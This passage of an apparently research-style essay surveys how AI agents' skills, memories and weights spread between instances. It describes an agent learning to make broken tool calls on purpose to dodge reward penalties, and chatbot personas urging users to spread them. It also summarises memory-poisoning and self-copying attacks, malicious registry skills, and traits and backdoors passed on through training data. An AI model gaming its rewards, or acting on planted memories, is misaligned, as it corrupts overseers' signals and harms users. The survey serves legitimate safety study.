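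| System | Source of new skills | What favours a skill | Who judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | GPT-4 writes programs for new tasks | The critic's approval, then a good match to a task | GPT-4 |
| Memento-Skills | A model rewrites skills after failures | Passing a test, then selection by the router | A judge with the correct answers |
| SkillForge | A second model rewrites mediocre skills | A high success rate | The benchmark's scoring rule |
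| EvoLib | The system extracts and merges lessons | Usefulness now and in later skills | The system itself |

In each case, developers designed how skills compete, so the process resembles selective breeding. Most everyday work has no known correct answer to check against, so an agent would need another signal, such as its own judgement or a user's rating, to decide which skills to keep. The customer service agent that learned to grant refunds shows how ratings can favour the wrong behaviour. A model that judges its own work could likewise keep a faulty skill because it doesn't notice the fault.

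### Why a skill is a better replicator than a note

A replicator is something whose copies preserve its structure, including whatever sets it apart from other versions. Skills fit this description better than memory notes because a skill usually has its own folder and name, whereas a note may be merged into a larger summary. Notes about one person's preferences are also of little use to anyone else, but thousands of people might want the same procedure for cleaning a spreadsheet.

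Skills also copy more faithfully than notes, which lose content when a model summarises them. Copying a skill folder keeps everything, even after a hundred copies. Skills change when people or agents edit them, so a useful version can spread unchanged for a while before someone creates a new one.

Many systems test skills before storing them, but they seldom test notes. Testing removes some failures early and makes the surviving skills more attractive to copy.

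The comparison has limits. A program that calls another program fails if it is copied alone. The same instructions can also have different effects depending on an agent's tools and permissions. A skill does not normally copy itself. A person or agent has to choose to install it, so how often it spreads depends on those choices as well as on how well it works.

### Flaws that pass the test

A copied folder also includes any flaws its test missed. Shao and colleagues studied this with agents that create and reuse tools. In each of 25 cases, the agent first received a harmless task, such as extracting files from an archive, and could save the tool it wrote. It then received a similar task with a security risk, such as extracting an archive built to write files outside the intended folder.

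Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in the second task in an average of 65.5% of cases. Rates ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, which is the rate for GPT-4o rather than the average.

Only about half of these failures came from the tool itself. In 34.5% of cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. An agent writing new code for the second task might also have made some of these mistakes, so comparing agents that reuse tools with agents that write new code would show how much of the risk comes from reuse.

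In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records. The tool worked as written, but it left in ages and postal codes that could help identify patients.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would adopt harmful tools from elsewhere. They hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B, the most cautious of the six models, refused only 7.3% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused just one. When told to check whether the project was safe, Qwen3-235B refused 69%. The models could therefore spot many of the problems but rarely checked for them unless told to. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

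### Public registries

Skills now spread through public registries, where anyone can publish them for others to install. One of the largest is ClawHub, which serves users of OpenClaw. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills there in March 2026 and 65,175 in June, 91 days later.

Some skills spread much more than others. The top 10% received 47% of the 62 million downloads, while the bottom half received 19%. Download counts do not measure how often agents use a skill or how well it works, and older skills have had more time to accumulate downloads.

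Of the skills listed in the registry in June, 97.5% were still listed in July. Downloads, stars and the number of files did not reliably predict which skills would remain. Among skills published before late March, those with more downloads were less likely to stay listed. Removal from the registry therefore does little to favour popular skills, so any selection among skills must happen mainly through what people and agents choose to install.

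Those choices often rest on little information. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, although 58% contained signs that they might run commands on the user's computer. The registry's three automated scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three checked. Based on two security specialists' review of 180 skills, the best scanner caught an estimated 61% of those that needed human review, and the worst 22%.

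*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that ClawHub's signals marked more than 30% of its skills as suspicious or malicious. The share that are attacks could be lower, because this figure includes skills marked only as suspicious. In the data that Xiong and Zhang collected, one scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

*SkillSieve* cites an audit of 2,857 skills that found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which came from a single campaign. So a harmful skill can become common in a registry because one attacker uploads it many times, even if few people want it.

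Ordinary publishers copy skills too. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) studies undeclared copying across public skills, including between different authors. Its detection method compares the description, instructions and code separately, because a copy may keep one part and change the others. Such copying can produce branching lineages of skills with small differences. Tracing the copies is also useful when someone finds a dangerous skill, because its relatives may have the same problem.

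## Memory shared between instances, agents and users

A skill in a public registry spreads when someone installs it. Memories can also spread beyond the agent that wrote them, sometimes without anyone deciding to share them.

Several agents can read from and write to a shared store, like the ones developers attach to Claude Managed Agents. An entry reaches every agent whose search returns it, and any of those agents can write a new entry based on it.

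A developer can also copy a snapshot of an agent's whole memory into a new agent. Software teams already share agent settings in a similar way. Check Point Research notes that developers who clone a project (download their own copy) automatically receive the Claude Code settings their teammates use. Anyone with permission to change the project can therefore change how everyone's agent behaves.

People and documents can also carry text between instances. A user may paste one chatbot's reply into a chat with another, or an agent may read an email that a different agent wrote.

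A private memory mostly continues a single lineage. Once a memory can be shared beyond its author, one entry can have many descendants, and some can have far more than others.

### When does a note spread?

Whether a note spreads depends on how often agents read it, how often a reading leads to a new copy, and how long copies last. Suppose agents read each copy of a note 20 times a day, and 3% of readings lead an agent to save a new note with the same content. These numbers, like the others in this example, are only illustrative. Then

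new copies per existing copy per day = 20 × 0.03 = 0.6.

The note spreads if people and agents delete fewer than 60% of its copies each day, and dies out if they delete more. In general, if r is the number of readings per copy per day, c is the chance that a reading produces a new copy, and d is the share of copies deleted per day, the note spreads when

r × c > d.

Sharing raises r. If only one agent reads the note, twice a day, the same 3% per reading gives 0.06 new copies a day, and deleting 6% of copies a day is enough to stop the growth.

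Small differences between notes can have large effects. Here are two notes that agents read equally often, each starting with 100 copies:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that produce a copy | 3% | 1% |
| New copies per copy per day | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Copies deleted per day | 30% | 30% |
| Daily change | +30% | −10% |
| Copies after ten days | about 1,380 | about 35 |

Even note A often disappears if it starts with a single copy, because someone may delete that copy before any agent reproduces it. In the standard model of random births and deaths, its chance of eventually disappearing is d / (r × c), or 50% here. If it starts with ten copies, the chance is about 0.1%.

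The growth is also limited, because a search returns only a few entries and copies in the same store split the readings. If ten copies share 20 readings a day, each gets two on average. The number of copies can keep growing only if the note reaches new stores or new readers.

*MEMSAD* (2026) applies an epidemic model to a simulated group of 20 agents. The simulation started with five planted entries and assumed a 30% chance that an agent would save a planted entry again after retrieving it. A loose filter reduced the number of new copies by 22%, but the planted entries reached agents as quickly as they did without a filter, because four of the five originals got past it. A stricter filter stopped the spread. So if all agents read the same store, removing later copies does little to slow the spread while the originals remain.

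### How agents share their work in CORAL

In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several agents work on the same problem and share folders instead of sending each other messages. Each agent edits its own copy of a program, and all of them can read three shared folders, one for past attempts and their scores, one for notes and one for skills.

An agent starts by looking at the leaderboard, the best attempts and the other agents' notes. It can load any earlier attempt and build on it. When the agent submits a new version, the harness records its score and the attempt it came from, so researchers can trace its ancestry.

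The harness also prompts the agents to maintain the folders. After every submission, it prompts the agent to write down what it learned. After every ten, it prompts the agent to summarize the notes and write new skills based on well-tested techniques. If an agent goes five submissions without improving, the harness instructs it to restart from the best-scoring attempt and try a different approach.

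The hardest speed test was a program that Anthropic published as an engineering challenge. The goal was to make it run in as few processor cycles as possible. The original took 147,734 cycles, and the best previously known version took 1,363. Using Claude Opus 4.6, one CORAL agent reached 1,350 after 56 submissions, and four agents reached 1,103 after 596.

In one note, an agent recorded that moving an operation to a less busy part of the processor had cut a program's running time from 1,187 cycles to 1,181. The agent explained why the change worked, warned that a similar change had made the program slower, and suggested what to try next. Another agent could use the note without repeating the experiment.

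The four agents made more than ten times as many submissions as the single agent, so the extra work might explain their better result. To check this, Qu and colleagues compared four agents that shared folders with the best of four agents working separately. The sharing agents did better on all three tasks. In another test, they stopped a single agent from writing notes and skills, and its best result on Anthropic's program worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601. This is good evidence that saved knowledge caused some of the improvement, although the agent was reusing only its own.

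According to the attempt records, 36% of attempts on Anthropic's program built on another agent's work, and these produced 66% of all new records. They set a new record 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, which implies a rate of about 5% for the rest.

These figures do not show that another agent's work is a better starting point than one's own. An agent can set a record more easily by starting from the current best version, which usually belonged to another agent because the four agents set similar numbers of records. But if this explains the figures, better attempts also had more descendants. The leaderboard and the advice to restart from the best attempt both encourage that pattern.

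Agents can share knowledge without copying each other's programs. On a puzzle about packing shapes into a grid, 12% of 67 attempts built directly on another agent's program, but 87% of rounds referred to knowledge that other agents had saved. The agents also kept a folder of methods that had never worked.

Mishra (2026), in *PRISM*, reports a similar pattern in a system that scores each memory's fitness as the share of its retrievals that led to a good response. Results improved faster when more of an agent's retrieved memories came from other agents, with a correlation of 0.89. This is weaker evidence than the CORAL tests, since a correlation cannot show that sharing caused the improvement.

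### Following a planted memory

CORAL's agents were trying to share useful work. Researchers can also study how an entry moves through memory, whether or not it is useful, by planting a recognisable one and tracking it. Most of these experiments come from computer security, where the planted entry represents an attack.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted instructions through five memory systems. The main test used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions each. In each sequence, an agent came across the instruction during its first task and then did ordinary tasks in later sessions.

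The researchers distinguished persistence, in which a later session retrieves the original entry, from propagation, in which it retrieves a new entry that also contains the instruction. They left retrieved memories out of the record that the agent saved after each session, so a new copy could arise only from what the agent said, did or read during the task.

These are the results with the model GPT-5.6-Luna:

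| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later sessions that retrieved it | Retrievals that included a new copy | Later tasks in which the agent followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 38% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 23% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 22% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 18% | 8% |

The instruction was the same for each kind of task, so most of the variation comes from the memory systems. Mem0, which extracts facts from a session, often left the instruction out. Graphiti nearly always stored it, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which often omitted it.

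Wording also affected copying. When the researchers revised the instructions so that agents would follow them more often, the share of retrievals that included a new copy rose in all five systems, by an average of 22 percentage points, although the researchers had not been trying to increase copying. This is probably because an agent that follows an instruction leaves traces of it in the record of its work, and the memory system then saves those traces. Two versions of an entry can therefore spread to different extents because they affect behaviour differently.

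Unrelated memories also made agents less likely to retrieve a planted instruction. In a test that mixed different kinds of tasks, Letta retrieved the instruction in 56% of later sessions. When its memory already contained about 50 unrelated conversations, this fell to 8%, and the agent never followed the instruction. Retrieval also dropped in the other systems, but their agents still followed the instruction in some later tasks.

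Each of these sequences used a single memory that no other agent could read. In a shared store, other agents could also read the original and its copies, so these might be read more often.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack called GhostWriter on AI office assistants that handle email and calendars. For example, a message might falsely announce a colleague's new email address, and the assistant might later send a document there. Across five memory designs and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted entries in memory, and the entries affected behaviour in about 60% of tests.

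Each test behind the second figure used a request chosen to match the planted entry, so the result does not show that a planted memory would affect 60% of ordinary tasks. The rate also varied by design and was lowest for ExpeL, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. ExpeL uses memories as examples of earlier attempts, so the model should be less likely to treat them as facts.

ExpeL and Mem0, which both rewrite information before saving it, were the only designs that sometimes failed to store a planted entry. Rewriting therefore gives some protection against harmful entries, but it can also lose a user's legitimate rules.

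In an attack called MemoryTrap, Cisco researchers changed Claude Code's memory in every project on a computer at once, and the change survived new sessions and restarts. They first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it each time. When they planted a different memory, Claude recommended putting a secret access key directly in a project's code and gave no security warning. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, which gives them less authority over the model.

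In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, warned that a planted memory could also reach other users and subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). Cisco's demonstration involved one user's computer, so it shows that a planted memory can persist across projects, but not that it can spread between people.

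Harmful entries may last longer if their effects are delayed, because there is more time to copy them before anyone has a reason to delete them. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks changed behaviour gradually, and others took effect only after a trigger. Both kinds could pass checks that looked at one step at a time, then cause harm in a later interaction.

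### What Hermes and OpenClaw pass on

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* compares how two popular open-source assistants save new knowledge. Hermes regularly reviews its recent conversations and writes new skills without asking the user. OpenClaw queues proposed changes for the user to approve.

The researchers ran 40 attack scenarios three times each using GPT-5. The scenarios included false memories, leaks of private information and skills that used up computing resources. All 40 planted items persisted in Hermes in every run, while OpenClaw held all 40 in its queue.

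Hermes has a security scanner, but by default it does not check the skills Hermes writes for itself. When the researchers put the same 40 items through the normal installation process, where the scanner does run, it blocked only one. The approval step therefore made much more difference than the scanner.

The test measured whether a change could become permanent without human approval. It did not measure whether people would notice the problem, and a user who approved everything would get much the same result as a Hermes user. An approval queue also helps only with changes that go through it. For *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) created 108 cases in which a single email is designed to plant a false fact or preference in a personal agent's memory without the user noticing. They conclude that ordinary messages can be a practical way to compromise an agent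 lastingly.

Hermes saves conversations without removing sensitive details, so a new agent that inherits a snapshot can receive passwords that a user mentioned to an earlier agent. OpenClaw tries to remove such details before it saves a memory. Over many generations, the record that Hermes agents inherit can describe the user more fully than any single conversation did. In one scenario, a user confided that work was stressful, and Hermes turned the conversation into a skill that looked for signs of the user's emotional state. Later agents would inherit that skill.

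A snapshot copies useful and harmful entries together. If people often copy a capable agent, a bad entry in its memory will spread even though it contributed nothing to the agent's success. Biologists call the similar effect in genes hitchhiking. The number of copies alone therefore does not show whether an entry caused the copying.

### Text carried by people and documents

Companies have already tried to place memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) found web links that ask a user's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source, often behind a button that offers to summarise a page. Over 60 days, it found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security company. Microsoft counted attempts, so the number of assistants that saved these memories is unknown.

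A link like this can put the same memory in many assistants, but those assistants do not normally pass it on. The number of copies depends mainly on how widely the company distributes the link and how many people click it. The links could still evolve if companies copied the wording that worked best. Free software already supplies ready-made versions of these links.

Text can also travel in a chain, with each recipient passing it to the next. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which ClawWorm, a self-copying attack, spread from one agent to another in 64.5% of 1,800 trials.

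In 2025, people began to report that chatbot personas were spreading between conversations, with users doing much of the copying. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted in long and often emotional conversations. Some users and their chatbots wrote "seeds", short prompts intended to bring out a similar persona in another conversation. Lopez traces nearly all the personas to ChatGPT, probably to the model GPT-4o. Users fairly often carried them to other models, in many cases apparently at the chatbot's suggestion.

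CivAI's *Parasitic AI* also describes users who answered each other online with text copied from their chatbots, so that the chatbots conversed through them. One Reddit user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." In about 30% of cases, the persona went on to direct a project, such as spreading seeds.

If the seeds work as described, they meet the basic requirements for inheritance because they differ from one another, people copy them, and they change how the receiving chatbot behaves. The reports are weaker evidence that the seeds caused the resemblance, since similar conversations with the same model might produce similar personas without copying. Comparing how seeds and unrelated texts affect fresh instances would help settle this.

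We also cannot tell from the reports how common such copying is, because personas whose users post about them are easier to find. *Persona Parasitology* notes that most discussion of the personas as parasites has been descriptive, and considers what the comparison would predict.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) studies self-propagating ideas in groups of AI agents. Agents that had adopted one often wrote about resonance, consciousness, and the model as a carrier of memory. Most of these themes had little to do with the idea itself, but they appeared in the prompts that started the spread. The agents therefore passed on a style along with the idea. CivAI's examples include similar language, such as messages signed "With resonance".

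Documents can carry a persona long after the original system is gone. Sydney was the codename of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its instructions leaked onto the internet. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), researchers had 12 models write a total of 4,536 fairy tales. Each model wrote some with no system prompt, some with Sydney's original instructions and some with only the sentence "You are Sydney." That sentence does not describe Sydney's character, so if it makes a model write like the original chatbot, the model must have learned about Sydney in training.

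## Weight updates during deployment

Notes and skills influence a model only through the text it reads. If experience changes the weights instead, the model can behave differently even when its context contains nothing from earlier sessions. Researchers call updating the weights in this way continual learning.

Developers train models in large blocks before release, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job usually has no effect on its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. A few products now update their models from live use, and researchers are testing more direct methods.

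### How experience reaches the weights

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. The company updates this model by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes well-scored actions more likely. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the scoring. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

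0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. To move the weights in that direction, Cursor uses a standard result:

direction of the update = average of (reward × ∇ log π(action | situation)).

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an action, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average must be taken over actions by the current version, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects fresh data before the next step. In 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

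By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, the model behind its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

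A slower method is to collect data from use and fine-tune the model on it now and then. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on examples of good answers.) Datawizz (2026) sells software for this. With a customer support model, for example, the software treats an employee's edit to a suggested reply as evidence of a better answer, and a reopened ticket as a failure. The company's announcement doesn't include the number of customers using the product or how much their models improve.

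Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. The usual method is LoRA, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

W₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights and stays frozen. Training changes only B and A, two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. Their width r is called the rank, and α sets the strength of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 8 its adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A provider could therefore keep a separate adapter for each customer or task.

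In the most experimental systems, an agent sets up its own training, or its weights change during a task. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) mentions SEAL, which learns to write its own training data and instructions for the update, and SIA, which changes both harness and weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service for deployed agents.

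| How the weights change | Example | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from live feedback | Cursor's Tab and Composer | In commercial use |
| Periodic fine-tuning on data from use | Datawizz's platform | On sale since January |
| Separate versions that learn from each organisation's use | Specialised versions of Composer | Cursor was exploring this in March |
| Training that an agent sets up, or updates during a task | SEAL and SIA | Research |

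### Catastrophic forgetting

A network stores what it has learned across shared weights, so learning something new can overwrite something old. Researchers first observed this more than 35 years ago in very small networks. They call it catastrophic forgetting because the loss can be sudden and complete.

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1. For the input (1, 1), it correctly outputs 2. We now train it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new case right but outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old one.

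The model could have learned both answers, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, but training did not find this solution because the old case was no longer in the data. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data, but they have to know which old abilities need protecting. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, but such tests can only catch losses in the abilities they cover.

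### Weights compared with notes

In *Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two channels using an agent that computes statistics from a company's server logs. The agent starts to fail when the log format changes. Retraining might fix this, but it puts a small local repair into weights that affect everything else the model does. Saving a note about the failure is easy, but the agent must find the note again and work out the repair each time. They prefer a third option, in which the agent writes a small program to convert the new format, tests it and saves it, much like a skill in a skill library.

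| | Text memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Files copy exactly, but summaries lose or change details | Weights copy exactly, but training may teach something other than the intended lesson |
| Capacity | The model can read only so much at once | Training can absorb patterns from billions of tokens, at the risk of forgetting |
| Legibility | A person can usually read the entry | Nobody can read a lesson directly from the weights |
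| Undoing | Delete or edit one entry | Restore an earlier version and lose everything learned since |

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes weight changes as irreversible because nobody can roll them back precisely. This is true of removing a single lesson, but a developer who saved the earlier weights can restore them. Adapters are easier to undo because training them leaves the original weights, W₀, unchanged. Removing an adapter restores the original model and doesn't affect other customers' adapters.

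The main argument for using weights is capacity, but not everyone thinks it is decisive. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the case that weight updates may prove unnecessary, because a model that could hold six months of work in its context could learn a job as an employee does. That depends on models using very long texts well. Lin and colleagues warn that stored text fills up with unverified notes, so each addition helps less.

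### Shared weights and separate adapters

A weight update can reach every instance of a model at once, whereas a memory note affects an agent only when the agent reads it. When Cursor replaces Composer with an updated version, a habit learned from some users' sessions reaches other users too.

The same update removes variation. Suppose one update makes all ten agents in the earlier example run the project's tests on 95% of tasks. The agents no longer differ in this habit, so the variance in the heritability formula is zero and the slope is undefined. However faithfully the weights are copied, there are no differences among these agents for selection to act on. Only a single lineage of versions remains, and it changes by development, as an assistant with a private memory does.

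Some variation returns when a company tries two versions of a model on different users and keeps the better one. This is selection, but among only a few versions, and the company decides which survive.

If each customer has an adapter trained on their own use, the adapters can vary, and a provider can copy a successful one for a new customer or train it further. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support a proposal by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry to treat adapters, fine-tuned models and merged models as genetic material. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for all of these, along with prompts, memories and tool libraries.

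An adapter is less portable than a skill folder. Training fits it to one set of original weights, so it may not work with another model, even one with weight matrices of the same size. When a provider replaces the underlying model, it usually has to retrain its adapters, while the text notes still work.

### Safety during self-training

Shao and colleagues tested what happens to safety when models train on tasks they generate themselves. They examined three existing systems:

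- In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them. The versions tested started from Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion weights.
- AgentGen generates simulated environments and planning tasks within them, then uses these to train an agent. The version tested started from Llama 3.1 70B.
- SEAgent learns to operate a computer. It finds the steps where it recently failed and generates harder tasks as it improves.

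All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models scored lower on safety tests after training. SEAgent became less safe in most of the categories tested. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites (fake pages that steal passwords) before training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the phishing pages. Shao and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting of risk awareness, and it fits the pattern in the two-weight example. The training tasks rewarded success at using a computer and may have included little that required caution.

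The researchers followed only Absolute-Zero over time. They ran 200 training steps on two of its 7-billion-weight models and tested them every ten steps on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of safe responses trended steadily down. By contrast, the customer service agent in their memory experiment was stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed after one well-rated refund.

A plausible reason for this difference is that a training step usually changes the weights only slightly, so the effects build up over many steps, while a note can have its full effect the first time the model reads it. But the evidence for the difference is weak, because the memory result comes from a single run and the two experiments used different models and tests. It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from self-training. Training the same models for 200 steps on programming tasks written by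 people would help answer this.

A steady decline should be easier to notice than a sudden one, but only if developers compare each version with the original. Suppose a model's safety score falls by half a percentage point with each update, and the developer rejects any update that scores more than one point below the previous version. After 40 updates, the score has fallen by 20 points, even though every update passed the check.

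### Continual Harness

An agent can also learn through text and weights at the same time. Karten and colleagues introduced Continual Harness in 2026 as a way for an agent to improve during one long run, without restarting the task. Feng, Karten and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, describe a later version with four parts that the agent can edit:

- the system prompt, which holds the current strategy and the ideas the agent is testing
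- memory, which holds facts and possible rules, each with a confidence score from 1 (a guess) to 5 (confirmed repeatedly)
- skills, which are short programs that can act in the game
- subagents, which handle parts of the task separately.

Before each move, the harness shows the model the current situation, recent events and an overview of what it has saved. The model can then act, run a skill or edit one of the four parts. At regular intervals, and after the model finishes or loses a level, a separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of the run. It works out which rules the record supports and rewrites all four parts. The agent then continues from where it was.

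The researchers tested this version with fixed weights on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover. On the 25 public games, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.5% for $774, while Hermes, the assistant that writes its own skills, scored 8.3% for $5,674 with the same model. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the comparison between the two systems matters more than their scores.

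Saved skills produced 62% of the actions that Continual Harness took. Hermes kept writing useful programs and throwing them away, and used only 0.07% of its tool calls to save skills or memories. Hermes completed more levels (70 against 64), but the scoring rewards efficiency. On the levels they completed, Hermes averaged 15.3 times as many actions as a human, and Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times as many.

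Part of that last gap comes from the systems' different action limits. Continual Harness had to stop a game once it used more than five times the human number of actions on a level, so its slowest attempts never counted as completed levels. Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. Each system played each game only once.

The original Continual Harness played Pokémon Red and Emerald and reached early and middle milestones, starting with no saved knowledge. But the model may have already learned some of what it needed about these games in training. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) found that leading models could recall nearly every step needed to progress in Pokémon Red, but less than 30% of the steps in fan-made games. An agent that passed several milestones in Pokémon Red never left the starting town in Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning during a run because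 its games are new to the model.

Continual Harness can also update the model. Rana and Singh cite it as an example of an agent that couples changes to its harness with changes to its weights during a single run. *Prime Agent* (2026) uses a form of Continual Harness in which each edit has a recorded cause and can be reversed. It connects harness and weights more slowly, keeping the weights fixed during use and providing records of the agent's work as training data for later models.

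Either arrangement allows a lesson to move from text into weights. A note changes what the agent does, the agent's actions become training data, and the trained model may then act the same way without the note. If it does, deleting the note will not remove the habit, so text memory can be harder to control than it looks.

### Is reinforcement learning a form of memory?

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers how an unwanted goal might spread from one instance of a model to later ones. One possible route is training the model every few days on recent conversations and code so that it can recall them later. Redwood doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback would work as a memory in this way, because people decide how strongly to reinforce each behaviour. An instance could pass on what it had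 learned only by behaving strategically during training, perhaps in coordination with other instances, and even then a specific conclusion might not get through.

Cursor's experience supports part of this argument. Its updates average over a huge number of interactions, so what one instance learned about one user's project has almost no effect on them. Reinforcement learning transmits general tendencies much better than messages.

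But people do not fully control those tendencies. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Failed attempts at hard tasks lowered Composer's reward, but discarded examples did not, so Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

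Nobody at Cursor had chosen to reinforce either habit, yet each update passed it on to the next version. Composer's rewards also come from automatically interpreting what users do, which leaves more room for such errors than having a person judge each answer. Redwood Research's point therefore holds for specific memories, but a model can inherit a tendency that nobody approved. Some tendencies may become stronger during training without earning any reward themselves.

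### Traits hidden in training data

Fine-tuning on a model's own outputs gives people even less control over what later versions inherit. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a model can pick up another model's traits from text unrelated to those traits.

In one experiment, a "teacher" model was told in its system prompt to love owls, then asked to continue lists of numbers. A "student", another copy of the same original model, was fine-tuned on the teacher's outputs after everything except the numbers had been removed. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Training on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction did not have this effect.

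Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They had the fine-tuned model generate numbers and removed 34 with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. When the training data was instead correct, harmless-looking solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8%, against less than 1% for comparison models.

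The student usually had to start from the same original model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why, and the idea is easiest to see when training minimises squared error. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small training step t gives the teacher its trait. The matrix J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights, so the teacher's outputs shift by about Jt. Training the student to match them, on any inputs at all, moves its weights by

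s = ηJᵀJt,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is s · t = η|Jt|², which cannot be negative. Unless Jt is zero, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction and so picks up some of the trait. If the two models start from different weights, J differs between them and the argument fails.

The theorem gives only the direction of one small step. In practice the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in small open-weight models trained with adapters, but only at certain adapter ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one case, a model named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time without it. Nief and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI fine-tunes the GPT models that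 showed the strongest effects in the original study.

The first experiments also used simple traits such as favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the effect to better letter counting, a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a trigger) and a tendency to hack in a task for agents. These results, too, depended on the exact setup. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determines which trait the student moves towards and the data determines how far.

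These experiments weaken the assumption that people control what a model inherits when they choose its training examples. The conditions are also easy to meet in deployment, where instances usually share the same original model and adapters can update it with little compute. The experiments do not refute Redwood Research's point about reinforcement learning, because they tested students fine-tuned to imitate a teacher.

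In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) put the same numbers in a model's context instead of training it on them, and its preferences did not change. An agent could therefore read another agent's harmless-looking log without picking up a hidden trait, while a model trained on that log might acquire it.

The owl teacher got its preference from its system prompt, much as an ordinary agent can get one from a memory file. So a company that deleted every memory from its agents' transcripts and trained the shared model on the rest might still pass on some of the memories' effects. The experiments did not test this with real agent memories. Researchers could easily do so by giving some agents a distinctive memory, training the model on their filtered transcripts, and checking a fresh instance for the trait.

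## How inherited differences become selection

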